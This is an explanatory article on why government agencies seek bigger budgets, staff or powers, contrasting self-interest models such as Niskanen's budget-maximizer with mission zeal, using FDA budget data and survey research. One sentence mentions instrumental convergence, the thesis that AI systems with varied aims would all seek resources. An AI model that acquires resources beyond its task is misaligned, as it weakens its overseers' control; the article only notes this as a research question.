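# Mission zeal and self-interest as causes of bureaucratic expansion

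## How agencies expand and why the motive is disputed

A government agency, which economists call a bureau, runs on a budget rather than on sales. Its money and powers come from a sponsor, usually a legislature, which can enlarge or shrink it. Agency officials often ask for a bigger budget, more staff or new powers, and social scientists have disagreed about why since the 1960s. Some think officials gain personally when their agency grows, while others think they believe in the work and want more of it done. The dispute has lasted partly because the two explanations predict many of the same requests.

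### Who asks, who decides and who knows

An agency needs a mandate and money from its sponsor, and it usually gets them separately. A law sets the mandate, meaning the tasks the agency may carry out and the powers it may use. A budget decision, typically made each year, provides the money. In the United States, Congress makes both decisions, but through different committees.

*The Role of Executive Agencies in Budget Development* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes how a federal agency prepares its budget request. Work starts about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. In most agencies the lower units write the first drafts. They usually estimate the cost of continuing existing programmes at current levels, then add new or modified ones. Managers at each level review the drafts, hear appeals and merge the results, until the head of the agency has a single request. The agency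 typically sends this in September to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. OMB's examiners compare it with the President's policies, question officials and send back an approved figure, which the agency can appeal. The agency then revises its request to match the final decision. The President sends the whole budget to Congress by the first Monday in February, and Congress can disregard it.

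The request that the public sees is therefore a poor guide to what officials wanted. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress may never learn of proposals that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) removed. At a hearing covered by Food Safety News (2014), Representative Nita Lowey asked Margaret Hamburg, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether the agency would need more than the $24 million increase before the committee, given that Congress was unlikely to authorise new fees. Hamburg replied that FDA needed the full amount in the President's budget to carry out its new food safety duties. OMB had already settled that amount, so her answer does not show whether she privately wanted more or less.

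The sponsor makes the final decision, but it depends on the agency to tell it what the work costs and how much remains undone. *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, a January 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, illustrates this dependence. FDA officials told the auditors that inspecting a food plant abroad cost about $38,700 on average, that inspecting a high-risk plant at home cost about $28,600, and that a new investigator needed about two years of training. A legislator pricing a request for more inspections has to multiply the number needed by the cost of each, and both figures come from the agency that would receive the money.

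A 2011 law set the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a rising target for foreign inspections, which reached 19,200 a year in 2016. From fiscal year 2018 to 2023, FDA averaged 917 a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had recommended in 2015 that FDA work out how many inspections would be enough, and in May 2023 FDA settled on 4,695 a year. Its officials did not send the analysis to Congress, which GAO said therefore "lacks the information it needs" to judge the programme. An official seeking growth might have been expected to publicise the figure, since it was about five times the number of inspections FDA was doing. But it was also about a quarter of the legal target, and FDA officials said they lacked the staff to do even 4,695. The episode shows that an agency can leave its sponsor uninformed, but not whether anyone did so in order to grow.

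Sponsors have some means of checking. Congress can order an agency to report its needs directly, and it employs its own auditors and budget analysts, though those auditors took their cost figures from the FDA.

### Four kinds of expansion

An agency's growth is easiest to see in its budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* gives FDA's total as $6.050 billion in fiscal year 2021 and $7.069 billion in 2026. Most of the increase came from user fees, which Congress also controls. Fee revenue rose by more than 30%, while appropriations from tax money rose by about 2%.

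Agencies can also expand by adding staff. The FDA's food programme employed the equivalent of 2,995 full-time workers in 2009 and 3,939 in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2018 and FY2019 Agriculture Appropriations* (2018).

An agency's mandate grows when its sponsor adds tasks or powers. The FDA Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 was the largest addition to FDA's food safety powers since the 1930s. Until then FDA had mostly reacted to outbreaks of illness. GAO's *Food Safety* (2026) describes nine sets of rules that FDA has since issued to prevent outbreaks, including standards for growing and packing fruit and vegetables on farms and for transporting food by lorry and train.

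Discretion, the range of decisions that a sponsor leaves to an agency, is harder to measure. The same 2011 law widened FDA's authority to suspend a food plant's registration, which FDA may do when it judges that the plant's food has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. A single statute can also add to an agency's duties while reducing its discretion. The law required FDA to inspect every high-risk domestic plant at least once in three years and every other domestic plant at least once in five, which left FDA less free to decide where to send its inspectors.

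FDA's funding did not keep pace with its new powers in the years after the law passed. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, had expected the new duties to add about $1.4 billion to spending across FDA and other federal agencies over five years. CBO's figure for FDA alone was $580 million. According to the news report quoted in SEJ's *Food Safety Law's Funding Is Far Below Estimated Requirement*, Congress had by then provided less than half of that amount. In 2013, a year of automatic cuts across the government, the food programme's appropriation fell to $797 million, below the 2011 figure of $837 million. The law also set a goal of 5,000 food staff by 2014, but FDA had 3,650 that year and still fewer than 4,000 in 2018.

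At the Food Safety and Inspection Service, the separate agency that inspects meat and poultry, the appropriation rose by 5% before inflation between 2011 and 2018, while staff fell from 9,465 to 9,054. The same pattern has appeared across the federal government on a far larger scale. Following presidential orders, the civilian workforce of 22 major agencies shrank by nearly 256,000 people, or more than 11%, between December 2024 and January 2026, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). Yet federal spending was 4% higher in the first 11 months of fiscal year 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, after CBO adjusted for the timing of payments, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

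A claim that officials want their agency to expand is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of expansion. An official who cares about rank may want more subordinates above all, while one who cares about clean food may instead want new authority to close dirty plants.

### Growth that no official sought

Much of the growth in government spending has causes other than officials' ambition. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) explains the $275 billion rise in federal outlays in fiscal year 2025 programme by programme. Spending on Social Security, the public pension system, rose by $121 billion because there were more beneficiaries, payments follow the cost of living, and a new law had raised some benefits. Medicare, the health programme for older people, cost $77 billion more as enrolment and payment rates rose. Interest on the public debt added $79 billion. The Department of Homeland Security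 spent an extra $26 billion, mostly on responses to disasters. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026) gives much the same causes for growth in the benefit programmes since then.

The law fixes who qualifies for pensions and health benefits, so spending rises when more people qualify, even if the agency doesn't ask for more money. CBO's explanations cover only this immediate cause. They don't address who campaigned for the law, and officials may have been involved in that campaign. Rising spending and benefit formulas are therefore both weak evidence of whether officials pushed for growth.

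Crises and public demand also enlarge agencies. Congress passed the food safety law after tainted eggs, peanut butter and spinach had made thousands of people ill. FDA's leaders asked for money to pay for it, and so did many people outside the agency. Food Safety News (2011) reported that Representative John Dingell, a strong backer of the law, wrote to the House leaders of the budget and appropriations committees asking them to provide the money "immediately". In 2014, twenty industry groups and companies, including Costco and Walmart, urged Congress to fund FDA at the level the administration had requested, because they wanted consumers to keep their confidence in food. State agriculture officials and relatives of people who had eaten contaminated food also wrote letters. For fiscal year 2019, the appropriations committees in Congress proposed to raise food safety funding while the administration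 proposed to cut it.

### One request, two motives

When officials do press for growth, self-interest in this debate means wanting it for what it brings them: pay, promotion, prestige, security or an easier job. Pay is often the least important of these. *Are future bureaucrats more prosocial?*, a study of what motivates people heading for public employment, notes that officials have little influence over their own salaries, so theorists who assume self-interest look to rewards such as the number of subordinates, the size of the budget or the size of the office. The best-known such theory is the budget-maximizing model, in which the head of an agency seeks the largest budget that the sponsor will grant.

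Mission zeal is the desire to expand an agency because one believes in its particular work. It is narrower than public service motivation, which is a general disposition to serve the public through public institutions. A food inspector, for example, may believe strongly in food inspection but have no special interest in the tax office's work.

A hypothetical chief of a food-safety agency with about 430 inspectors asks the legislature for 100 more. She explains in her letter that inspections are behind schedule, that a recruit needs two years of training, and that nearly a quarter of her inspectors could retire immediately. (FDA officials described all of this to GAO in 2024, when the agency had 432 investigators.) If the legislature agrees, she will run a larger organisation, with more promotions to give and a stronger case for her own, and she will be harder to blame for the next outbreak.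 She would write the same letter whether she wanted these advantages or had concluded from the files on the last outbreak that more inspections would have saved lives.

She might also leave out the same things. In July 2024, the FDA had filled only 90% of its investigator posts, and nearly a third of the domestic inspections it counted towards its targets from 2018 to 2023 were attempts that investigators could not complete, for instance because the plant had gone out of business. A careerist has an obvious reason not to dwell on such facts, but so does someone who fears that a hesitant legislature will use them as a reason to hold back and that people will fall ill as a result. The chief may have both motives and be unable to say how much each contributes.

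A different offer might distinguish the two motives. The FDA already pays states to carry out some of its inspections. Suppose the legislature offered to fund 100 state inspectors and none for the chief's own agency. This would give her most of what she had asked for if she wanted safer food, but nothing if she wanted a larger staff. Refusing the offer would not prove that she wanted rank, because she might sincerely think her own staff do the job better.

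Do officials push for growth out of mission zeal or self-interest, and what difference does the motive make? Researchers now ask a version of this question about AI systems because of a thesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different aims would all have reason to acquire resources.

The motive of an agency's chief affects how the agency would spend extra money from its sponsor. A self-interested chief may spend part of it on lighter workloads or better offices, so the public would get fewer inspections than it paid for. A zealous chief would spend it on inspections, possibly more of them than the public would choose to fund. *Pro-social motivation, effort and the call to public service*, a paper on who enters government work, cites a 2007 argument by the economist Canice Prendergast that officials who care about others can be too generous to the people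 a programme serves. This is a theoretical prediction, not a measurement, but it gives a reason to doubt that an agency full of well-meaning people will settle at the right size.

The remedy also depends on the motive. If an agency chief's grade rises with the size of her staff, the legislature can break that link. A chief who wanted the promotion then loses much of her reason to ask for more staff, but one who is worried about the next outbreak will still make the same request next year.

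## Self-interest: growth as personal reward

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked as an analyst in the US Defense Department, devised the budget-maximizing model. According to *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (Weimer, 2013), economists of the time usually assumed that governments intervened selflessly where markets failed. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), Niskanen instead asked what the head of an agency would do if a bigger budget brought personal rewards. He concluded that the agency would tend to grow until the public was paying as much for its work as the work was worth. He developed the argument at book length in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971).

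### The budget as an all-or-nothing offer

Niskanen listed what an official might want: salary, the perquisites of office, public reputation, power, patronage, ease of managing the agency and ease of making changes. He contended that all of these rise with the agency's total budget, so a theorist can treat the official as simply wanting the largest possible budget. *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* (Dollery and Hamburger, 1995) notes that an increase in the budget makes an agency easier to manage and to change, but a large budget does not in itself do so.

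Ease of making changes is an odd item in a list of selfish rewards, because a reformer wants it as much as a careerist does. Niskanen accepted this, and thought the budget was a good enough proxy even for the aims of officials who cared little about money and a great deal about making changes in the public interest. He remarked that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their agencies' budgets. Evidence that officials seek bigger budgets therefore supports his model but doesn't show that they are selfish.

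His other main assumption is that an agency offers its sponsor a whole programme of work in return for a whole budget. A shop's customer can stop buying when the next item is no longer worth its price, but the sponsor in the model can only accept or refuse the entire package. This gives the agency the power of a monopolist who makes an all-or-nothing offer.

Suppose a sponsor will pay at most 100Q − 0.5Q² for Q units of an agency's work, and each unit costs 60 to produce. Each unit is worth a little less than the one before, from almost 100 for the first to about 60 for the fortieth, so the efficient output is 40 units. Those 40 units are worth 3,200 to the sponsor and cost 2,400, which leaves a net benefit of 800.

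An agency head who wants the largest budget will propose more than 40 units. The next 40 add 1,600 to the programme's value and 2,400 to its cost, which uses up the whole net benefit. At 80 units the programme costs 4,800, which is the most the sponsor will pay for it. Any larger programme would cost more than the sponsor would pay. Auditors would find no idle staff or padded contracts, since the agency does all its work at the lowest possible cost. The loss comes from doing too much work, because the last unit is worth about 20 and costs 60.

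If each unit costs only 40, the efficient output is 60 units, which are worth 4,200 and cost 2,400. The budget-maximizer now stops at 100 units, where the sponsor's maximum payment peaks at 5,000. The work costs 4,000, so the agency has slack of 1,000, and its head has no reason to look for the lowest cost or to reveal it. With these figures, the agency produces too much whether the unit cost is above or below 50, but it has slack only when the cost is below 50.

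In Niskanen's own example, where costs rise with output, competing firms would have produced 100 units and the agency produced about 167. The surplus going to suppliers of labour and materials rose from 1,250 to about 3,470, so he expected them to help agencies campaign for growth.

### Slack instead of size

In the first case above, the agency is too big but does its work at the lowest possible cost. Niskanen had seen a good deal of waste in government, and his former student Weimer recalls that this result troubled him. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger addressed this problem in 1974 by proposing that officials value slack, the gap between the budget and the lowest cost of the work, rather than the budget itself.

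A company manager can often take a share of the profit, but civil service rules stop an official from taking home slack, the part of the budget beyond what the work costs, as income. The official can still enjoy it at work, as extra staff, better offices or a slower pace. Weimer points out that the official also has a reason to hide the slack, since a sponsor that discovered the true cost of the work would offer less the following year.

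An official who cared only about slack would choose the efficient amount of work and overcharge for it. The table compares this official with the budget-maximizer and with an agency that does the efficient amount of work at cost.

| Unit cost | Agency head's aim | Units of work | Budget | Cost of the work | Slack | Sponsor's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Efficient output at cost | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 800 |
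| 60 | Largest budget | 80 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | Most slack | 40 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 800 | 0 |
| 40 | Efficient output at cost | 60 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 40 | Largest budget | 100 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 40 | Most slack | 60 | 4,200 | 2,400 | 1,800 | 0 |

Niskanen (1975), in *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, took up the idea and combined it with his own. In this version the official wants income and perquisites, and both depend partly on output and partly on slack. Suppose the official's satisfaction is proportional to Q^m × S^n, where S is slack and m and n are the weights on output and slack. With a unit cost of 60, the official's preferred output is then

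Q = 80 × (m + n) / (m + 2n).

The agency produces 80 units, as in the original model, if slack carries no weight, and 40 if output carries none. With equal weights, it produces about 53 units on a budget of about 3,910, of which about 710 is slack, so it is both too large and wasteful. Wyckoff, in *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time*, argued that rising incomes shift the choice towards slack, and predicted that modern US federal agencies would pursue slack more than size.

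Slack distinguishes self-interest from mission zeal better than a large budget does, because slack funds no extra work and so has little appeal for an official committed to the mission.

### Can the sponsor learn what the work costs?

Both versions need a sponsor that does not know the cost of the work or cannot act on what it knows. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* describes how the agency in the model misleads its sponsor. The agency finds the largest programme it can deliver for just under what the sponsor would pay, and exaggerates the cost of anything smaller. If each unit costs 60, the agency head would have to tell the sponsor that 40 units cost at least 3,200, or 80 each. Otherwise the sponsor would see that the smaller programme was the better bargain.

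Ignorance of costs and the all-or-nothing offer cause different losses. A sponsor that insisted on 40 units but could not check their cost might pay up to 3,200, including 800 of slack. A sponsor that knew the cost but could only say yes or no might accept 80 units at their true cost of 4,800. Better auditing would help in the first case, but in the second the sponsor would need the power to propose a different programme.

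Real sponsors have some of that power. In *A Reassessment*, Niskanen (1996) wrote that his original picture of a passive sponsor was wrong, and that as a former budget official he had known better. Reviewers dig for information, bargain seriously and almost always change the agency's proposal. Miller and Moe (1983) kept the budget-maximizing agency but varied how the legislature bargained with it. They found that the outcome depended on both the legislature's methods and the agency's aims.

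Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe, whose 1975 argument Niskanen adopted, pointed out that a legislature can also observe an agency directly, set up a rival or buy information from its junior staff. It will do more of this only while the extra control is worth more than it costs. The sponsor in the example could gain at most 800 from perfect control when a unit costs 60, so it would not pay more than that. Individual legislators may have even less reason to seek this control, because each receives only a small share of the benefit when an agency becomes more efficient. Niskanen thought that members of oversight committees often used their power to win contracts and jobs for their own districts instead.

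A competing supplier can reveal costs more cheaply. If a state government would do the same work for 65 a unit, the agency could not charge 80, and its slack could not exceed 5 a unit. The states that carry out inspections for the FDA could offer Congress such a comparison, although a state inspection may not be equivalent to a federal one.

The sponsor's position also depends on what happens if it refuses the agency's offer. In the original model, refusal leaves it with nothing. In practice, Niskanen noted, the two sides usually bargain upwards from a base such as last year's budget. Suppose the sponsor in the example could fall back on 20 units at a cost of 1,200, for a net benefit of 600. It would then reject any offer with a smaller net benefit, so the agency could obtain at most 60 units for 3,600. That is still more than the efficient 40, but the excess is half as large as in the original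 model.

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal found this pattern in votes on school budgets in Oregon and New York. Spending per pupil was usually higher than the median voter preferred. It was about 15% higher where the fallback budget would not have kept the schools running than where it would have. Niskanen considered this probably the strongest evidence for his general theory. It is good evidence that whoever proposes the budget can exploit a bad fallback, but weak evidence about motive, because school officials who believed in smaller classes could exploit it just as well.

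### Does pay follow the budget?

The premise that officials gain from growth is easiest to test with salaries. In 1975 Niskanen thought the evidence for this was good, and cited a study of public schools by Robert Staaf as showing that an official's pay, status and freedom of action rise with the budget. Johnson and Libecap (1989) tested the claim on US federal employees in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* and found no significant positive relationship between an agency's growth and its salaries.

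In *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group*, Johnson and Libecap (1994) compared the change in each agency's pay with the change in its staff numbers. They used a sample of 15,000 white-collar employees in 1980 and 1985, spread over 45 agencies, and adjusted for differences between the employees. Only one of their many tests showed a statistically significant gain from growth, and even there an agency would have had to double in size to raise its salaries by 4.4% relative to an agency that did not grow. That result disappeared when they left out the Defense Department. On the 4.4% estimate, the food-safety chief who wants to add 100 inspectors to her 430 would raise pay in her agency by roughly 1%.

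Civil service rules largely explain why federal employees seem to gain little from their agency's growth. Federal white-collar staff are on a national pay scale, and they usually all get the same percentage rise, however their own agency has fared. Promotion depends heavily on seniority, so many people move up even if the agency doesn't grow. When a senior post opens, outsiders can compete for it. Growth across the whole government did not seem to raise pay either. Johnson and Libecap found no significant link between the size of the federal white-collar workforce and the pay rises that Congress granted from 1949 to 1990. Over the same period, state and local employment grew by 292% and federal civilian employment by only 63%, yet the average federal wage stayed between 1.22 and 1.39 times the state and local average.

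Officials also had an easier way to raise pay. Supervisors could reclassify a job at a higher grade than its duties warranted, and the average federal grade rose from 8.16 in 1980 to 8.39 in 1984. Johnson and Libecap estimated that this practice added 3% to the typical employee's salary between 1980 and 1985, beyond what Congress had authorised. An agency could get most of the pay increase that would come from doubling in size by rewriting job descriptions.

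These results cover ordinary white-collar staff, whereas Niskanen's model is about the head of the agency. A larger agency might still bring its head more prestige or a better next job, which salary data would not show. Figures on senior posts are a little more relevant, but they also suggest that top jobs can multiply without much growth in total employment. Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, cites research on the US federal workforce between 1959 and 1978. The share of employees in the top five of its eighteen grades rose from 6.5% to 14%, while total employment rose only from 2.24 million to 2.48 million.

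In Canada, growing agencies have added many senior posts. According to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Budget 2025 and the worsening public service executive-to-rank-and-file ratio*, the number of assistant deputy ministers, who rank roughly with corporate vice-presidents, has risen by nearly 50% since 2015. At Transport Canada, it doubled while non-executive staff grew by 27%. This would happen if growth helped ambitious officials, but it would also happen if departments had simply become more top-heavy. A researcher would have to follow individual careers in growing and shrinking agencies to distinguish between these explanations.

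Niskanen suggested in 1968 that the sponsor could pay the top 5% of an agency's staff less as the agency's budget for a given amount of work rose. If salaries barely follow budgets anyway, this would do little to reduce officials' existing temptation to seek larger budgets. It would work, if at all, by giving them a new reason to economise.

### Officials who would rather not run a large agency

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, kept the assumption that officials are self-interested but doubted that senior officials want large budgets. A budget increase benefits an agency's many officials whether or not they helped to win it. Each official therefore has to weigh the effort of seeking an increase against the personal gain multiplied by the chance that this effort will secure it. Junior staff may gain a good deal from new posts but have little influence over the budget. Senior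 staff have that influence, but they do most of the arguing for the money and benefit less from it.

How much officials gain from growth also depends on which budget grows. Dunleavy separated the core budget, which an agency spends on its own staff and running costs, from the programme budget, which includes money it passes on to others. A pensions agency may hand out billions and keep very little for itself. Its head would face hard questions for requesting higher pensions and would get no extra staff or better offices if the request succeeded. An inspection agency spends nearly all its money on its own operations. Dunleavy therefore expected officials to push for growth mainly in agencies with a large core budget relative to the programme budget.

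In his view, senior officials would prefer small units close to political power, with interesting policy work, wide discretion and little routine management. They would try to create such units by handing routine work to other bodies, a strategy he called bureau-shaping. So if the food-safety chief accepted state inspectors in place of her own, it might simply be because she was glad to let someone else recruit and supervise them.

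Dollery and Hamburger tested both theories on the Australian federal government, using its records for 1982–83 and 1991–92. They measured growth mainly by staff numbers, because accounting changes had made the budgets hard to compare. Niskanen's model implied that most agencies would grow. Total staff fell from 248,138 to 230,030, although much of the fall came from jobs moving to government corporations outside the budget. Among agencies that lasted the whole decade, excluding the ten largest and ten smallest, average staff rose 17%, from 317 to 371.

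Dunleavy's predictions did worse. Only 15 of the 67 agencies the government created during the decade clearly fitted the pattern of splitting policy work from routine delivery. The ratio of core budget to programme budget did not correlate with growth. Staff at agencies that mainly pay out money, where he expected little pressure to expand, rose from 22,874 to 27,389. One of his predictions held up. Officials did not effectively resist the commercialisation of their agencies, even when it cut staff heavily.

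Dollery and Hamburger thought the pattern better matched the priorities of the Labor governments in office throughout the period. Employment in social services rose by 35%, while staffing in defence, intelligence and foreign affairs fell by 19%. The study is not conclusive, because it covered only one country over one decade and did not control for population or economic growth. But it suggests that officials have less power over the size of their agencies than both theories assume.

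### What Niskanen changed his mind about

By the 1990s Niskanen had given up his best-known assumption, that officials maximize their agencies' budgets. He accepted Johnson and Libecap's finding that officials' salaries are only weakly tied to those budgets, and wrote that theorists should drop the assumption entirely and assume instead that officials maximize slack. He also thought his years in defence might have misled him, because military officers can win promotion only within their own service and so have a strong reason to want it to grow, whereas many civilian officials can advance by moving to another agency.

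He now expected officials to share the surplus with the politicians who oversee them. An agency might place a contract in a committee member's district and keep the freedom to spend the rest of the surplus as it liked. He argued that this made inefficiency normal in government, and pointed to American defence spending in the 1980s, which rose by 60% after inflation with no significant improvement in readiness. But he admitted that he did not know how to divide such waste between officials and politicians, so the figure is weak evidence about officials' motives. Weimer describes the results of empirical tests of the model as mixed overall.

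Niskanen wrote that some of his best friends were civil servants, and he found them intelligent, hard-working and sincerely devoted to their organisations. He thought they behaved differently from business managers because their jobs rewarded different things. People with particular tastes might well choose government work, but his theory did not depend on this.

Niskanen did allow for officials who care about the work itself. He called them zealots, a term he took from the economist Anthony Downs. A zealot wants as much output as possible and so has a reason to cut waste, since slack uses up money that could pay for more work. In the example with a unit cost of 60, a zealot would ask for the same 80 units and 4,800 budget as the original budget-maximizer. Niskanen therefore came to regard his first model as a special case that described zealots. He believed that zealots usually lose, because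 other officials and politicians benefit from the slack they want to eliminate. His evidence was mostly his own career, much of which he said he had spent as a zealot for efficiency.

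## Mission zeal: growth as a means to the work

Niskanen borrowed the word "zealot" from Anthony Downs. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) assumed that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time. But he thought many are also loyal to something larger than themselves, and he classified those officials by how large that thing is.

### Five kinds of official

Two of Downs's types care only about themselves. Climbers want power, income and prestige, and can get them by winning promotion, building up their current job or moving to a better one elsewhere. Conservers want security and convenience. They dislike change because they might lose what they have, so a conserver in charge of the food-safety agency might regard 100 recruits mainly as two years of training and disruption. Self-interest therefore gives climbers a reason to seek growth but can give conservers a reason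 to avoid it.

The other three types combine self-interest with loyalty. A zealot is loyal to a narrow policy or idea. Downs's example was Billy Mitchell, the American officer who campaigned for military aircraft. An advocate is loyal to a broader set of policies or to a whole organisation, such as a university. Advocates judge fairly between proposals inside the organisation but take its side against outsiders. A statesman is loyal to the nation or society as a whole.

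Suppose the food-safety agency received an unexpected $10 million. A zealot for inspection would hire inspectors. An advocate for the agency would compare inspectors with laboratory tests and might choose the tests. A statesman would also consider whether a hospital could save more lives with the money, and might offer to give the money up. All three could be sincere, but only the statesman would give any weight to work outside the agency.

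Downs thought that zealots want power partly because they enjoy it and partly because it lets them carry out the policies they believe in. Even statesmen, in his account, want power and prestige partly because they enjoy influence. A zealot in Downs's sense can therefore be partly self-interested, which makes it harder to infer an official's motives from a request for a larger budget.

Later writers have often simplified this scheme. The public administration scholar Borins objected to a newspaper obituary that said self-interest governed all five types. O'Leary (2019), in *Public Service Motivation*, made a similar complaint about researchers who cite Downs and Niskanen as if both had assumed that officials are simply selfish. O'Leary overcorrected slightly by saying that Downs had only one purely selfish type, when he had two.

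Downs developed the theory in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). According to Borins, the book listed nine motives, five selfish and four altruistic. The closest to mission zeal was an altruistic one, commitment to a specific programme or policy. The 1964 paper had not listed this motive separately, but had included loyalty to an idea under loyalty in general.

An official's post can matter as much as temperament. Wikisum's *Downs*, a set of student notes on two chapters of the book, records that zealots make poor general administrators because they refuse to be impartial and antagonise their colleagues, and that they rarely reach the top. Statesmen are misfits, and their jobs usually force them to behave like advocates. If this is right, the person who signs an agency's budget request is more likely to be an advocate than a zealot in Downs's strict sense. An advocate would still want the agency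 to grow, but would care less about which part grew.

Zeal does not always favour growth. In *Anthony Downs on Personalities within Organizations*, Kling calls Elon Musk a zealot confronting the conservers of Washington, and Musk's cause was cutting government. Zealots want an agency to expand only if their cause requires more of what the agency does.

Other researchers use the word "zealot" more loosely. In Gailmard and John Patty's model (2007), "zealots" are all officials who care about policy, and "slackers" are those who don't. That definition would include Downs's statesmen, who might well oppose a budget increase for their own agency.

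### Measuring the wish to serve

Most researchers who survey officials about their commitment measure public service motivation (PSM) instead of zeal. James Perry and Lois Wise gave the concept its best-known definition in 1990, quoted in Lewis's *Measurement and Public Service Motivation* as "an individual's predisposition to respond to motives grounded primarily or uniquely in public institutions". Perry and Wise divided these motives into rational, norm-based and affective ones. In Alobaydi, Johnson and Templin's (2019) examples, shaping policy or arguing for a particular policy is a rational motive, loyalty to the government is norm-based, and pursuing a noble cause is affective.

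According to *Creating a Motivated* (2019), the rational category of public service motivation (PSM) includes actions that satisfy the official personally, since making policy can be exciting and dramatic. PSM was therefore never meant to be the exact opposite of self-interest, although researchers often present it that way.

Perry turned the idea into a questionnaire in 1996, with 24 statements covering attraction to policymaking, commitment to the public interest, compassion and self-sacrifice. Researchers in several countries had trouble getting consistent results from it. Kim, Vandenabeele and colleagues tried to fix it in *Investigating the Structure and Meaning of Public Service Motivation across Populations*. In 2010 they surveyed 2,868 local government officials in 12 countries, asking each to rate 33 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They kept the 16 statements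 that worked best statistically. The table shows one from each of the four revised dimensions.

| Dimension | Sample statement | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction to public service | "Meaningful public service is very important to me" | 4.18 |
| Commitment to public values | "To act ethically is essential for public servants" | 4.41 |
| Compassion | "I feel sympathetic to the plight of the underprivileged" | 3.87 |
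| Self-sacrifice | "I am willing to risk personal loss to help society" | 3.02 |

Officials agreed readily with statements that involved no personal sacrifice and were close to neutral on those about personal loss. Self-sacrifice was also only loosely related to commitment to public values, with a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.85 between commitment to public values and attraction to public service.

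The scores are not a sound basis for ranking countries by their officials' devotion. The same four dimensions appeared in all 12 countries, but individual statements measured them better in some countries than in others, so a score of 4 in Denmark may not mean the same as a 4 in South Korea. The samples were also uneven. In most countries the researchers used whichever municipalities they could easily reach, and response rates ranged from 4.5% in Italy to 76.7% in China.

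A more serious limitation for the study of expansion is that none of the 16 statements mentions the respondent's own agency or its work. The original pool included one statement that came close to measuring a taste for spending, that everybody is entitled to good service "even if it costs a lot of money". It averaged 3.67, and Kim and colleagues dropped it when they shortened the list. One statement they kept does mention money, but it concerns willingness to support a good plan for the poor at the respondent's own expense.

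O'Leary raised a related objection, that PSM theory does not explain which public an official serves or what happens when groups' interests conflict. Shoppers may want more food inspections while small producers want fewer. Two officials with the same high PSM score could take opposite sides, both believing that they were serving the public.

A high PSM score may therefore identify Downs's statesmen better than his zealots. A statesman who thought the money would do more good elsewhere would ask for less, so high scorers might on average request no more than others, even if zealots requested a great deal. An experiment that found no link between PSM and budget requests would be evidence against the idea that general public spirit makes agencies grow, but it would provide little evidence about people devoted to one agency's work.

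### Ideology, satisfaction and turf

PSM scores may also partly reflect political ideology. Lewis, a political scientist, pointed out in 2010 that Perry's questionnaire covered the importance of social equity, social programmes and government intervention. People who scored high on such items would also count as liberal by most American definitions. If liberal officials asked for more money for a welfare agency, a researcher might credit their public spirit when the cause was their politics.

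Perry had tested for a link with ideology in 1997 and found none in the overall score. But Lewis noticed two opposite differences that disappeared when the parts of the score were added together. Conservatives scored higher on attraction to policymaking, which the questionnaire measured with statements such as "Politics is a dirty word" (agreement lowered the score), while liberals scored higher on self-sacrifice. These two parts were negatively correlated, so it is doubtful that they measured a single disposition.

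Lewis based his argument on the wording of the statements and on Perry's correlations, and did not measure the overlap himself. The revised questionnaire partly addresses his concern by dropping the statements about politics. It still includes statements expressing sympathy for the underprivileged and support for a plan to help the poor, which probably appeal more to the left. Measuring ideology separately would be the simplest remedy, but Lewis noted that the government surveys many researchers rely on cannot ask about political views.

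He also warned that being happy in their jobs may lead people to report more public spirit. In *Managing Organizations to Sustain Passion for Public Service*, Perry cites a 2017 review he co-wrote as evidence that managers can strengthen PSM. If PSM does respond to conditions at work, a growing agency may have more motivated staff because it is growing. A single survey could not distinguish this from motivated staff making the agency grow.

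Another difficulty is that serving others feels good. O'Leary argued that the altruism in Perry's questionnaire is what economists call warm-glow altruism, in which people help partly for the satisfaction of helping. One of Perry's statements is that serving citizens would feel good even without pay. Kim and colleagues tested a version of it but left it out of their final 16 statements.

What an official asks for would depend on the source of her satisfaction. If the food-safety chief's came from safer food, she would be about as pleased with 100 state inspectors as with 100 of her own, provided they did the job equally well. If it came from her own part in making food safe, she would prefer to run the programme herself. The second motive would make her look like an empire-builder, even though neither involves pay, promotion or prestige.

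Concern about turf can also make officials want their agency to grow, even without zeal or ambition. Downs proposed that every agency tries to stake out, defend and expand a territory of policy. Other agencies' uncoordinated decisions can disrupt its work, and taking over a neighbouring task may be a way to prevent that. He also expected some agencies to make their policies too narrow in order to avoid fights over territory, so concern about turf does not always lead to growth. In his view, as agencies age they come to care less about doing their work well and more about preserving their structure, even while they take on new functions.

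Some researchers have looked for these types and attachments among real officials. Gene Brewer and Robert Maranto applied Downs's types to a 1987 survey of US federal officials. Any such classification depends on what officials say about themselves, and a climber has good reason to describe personal ambition as loyalty. Anonymity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because some people sincerely believe their own promotion would be good for the country.

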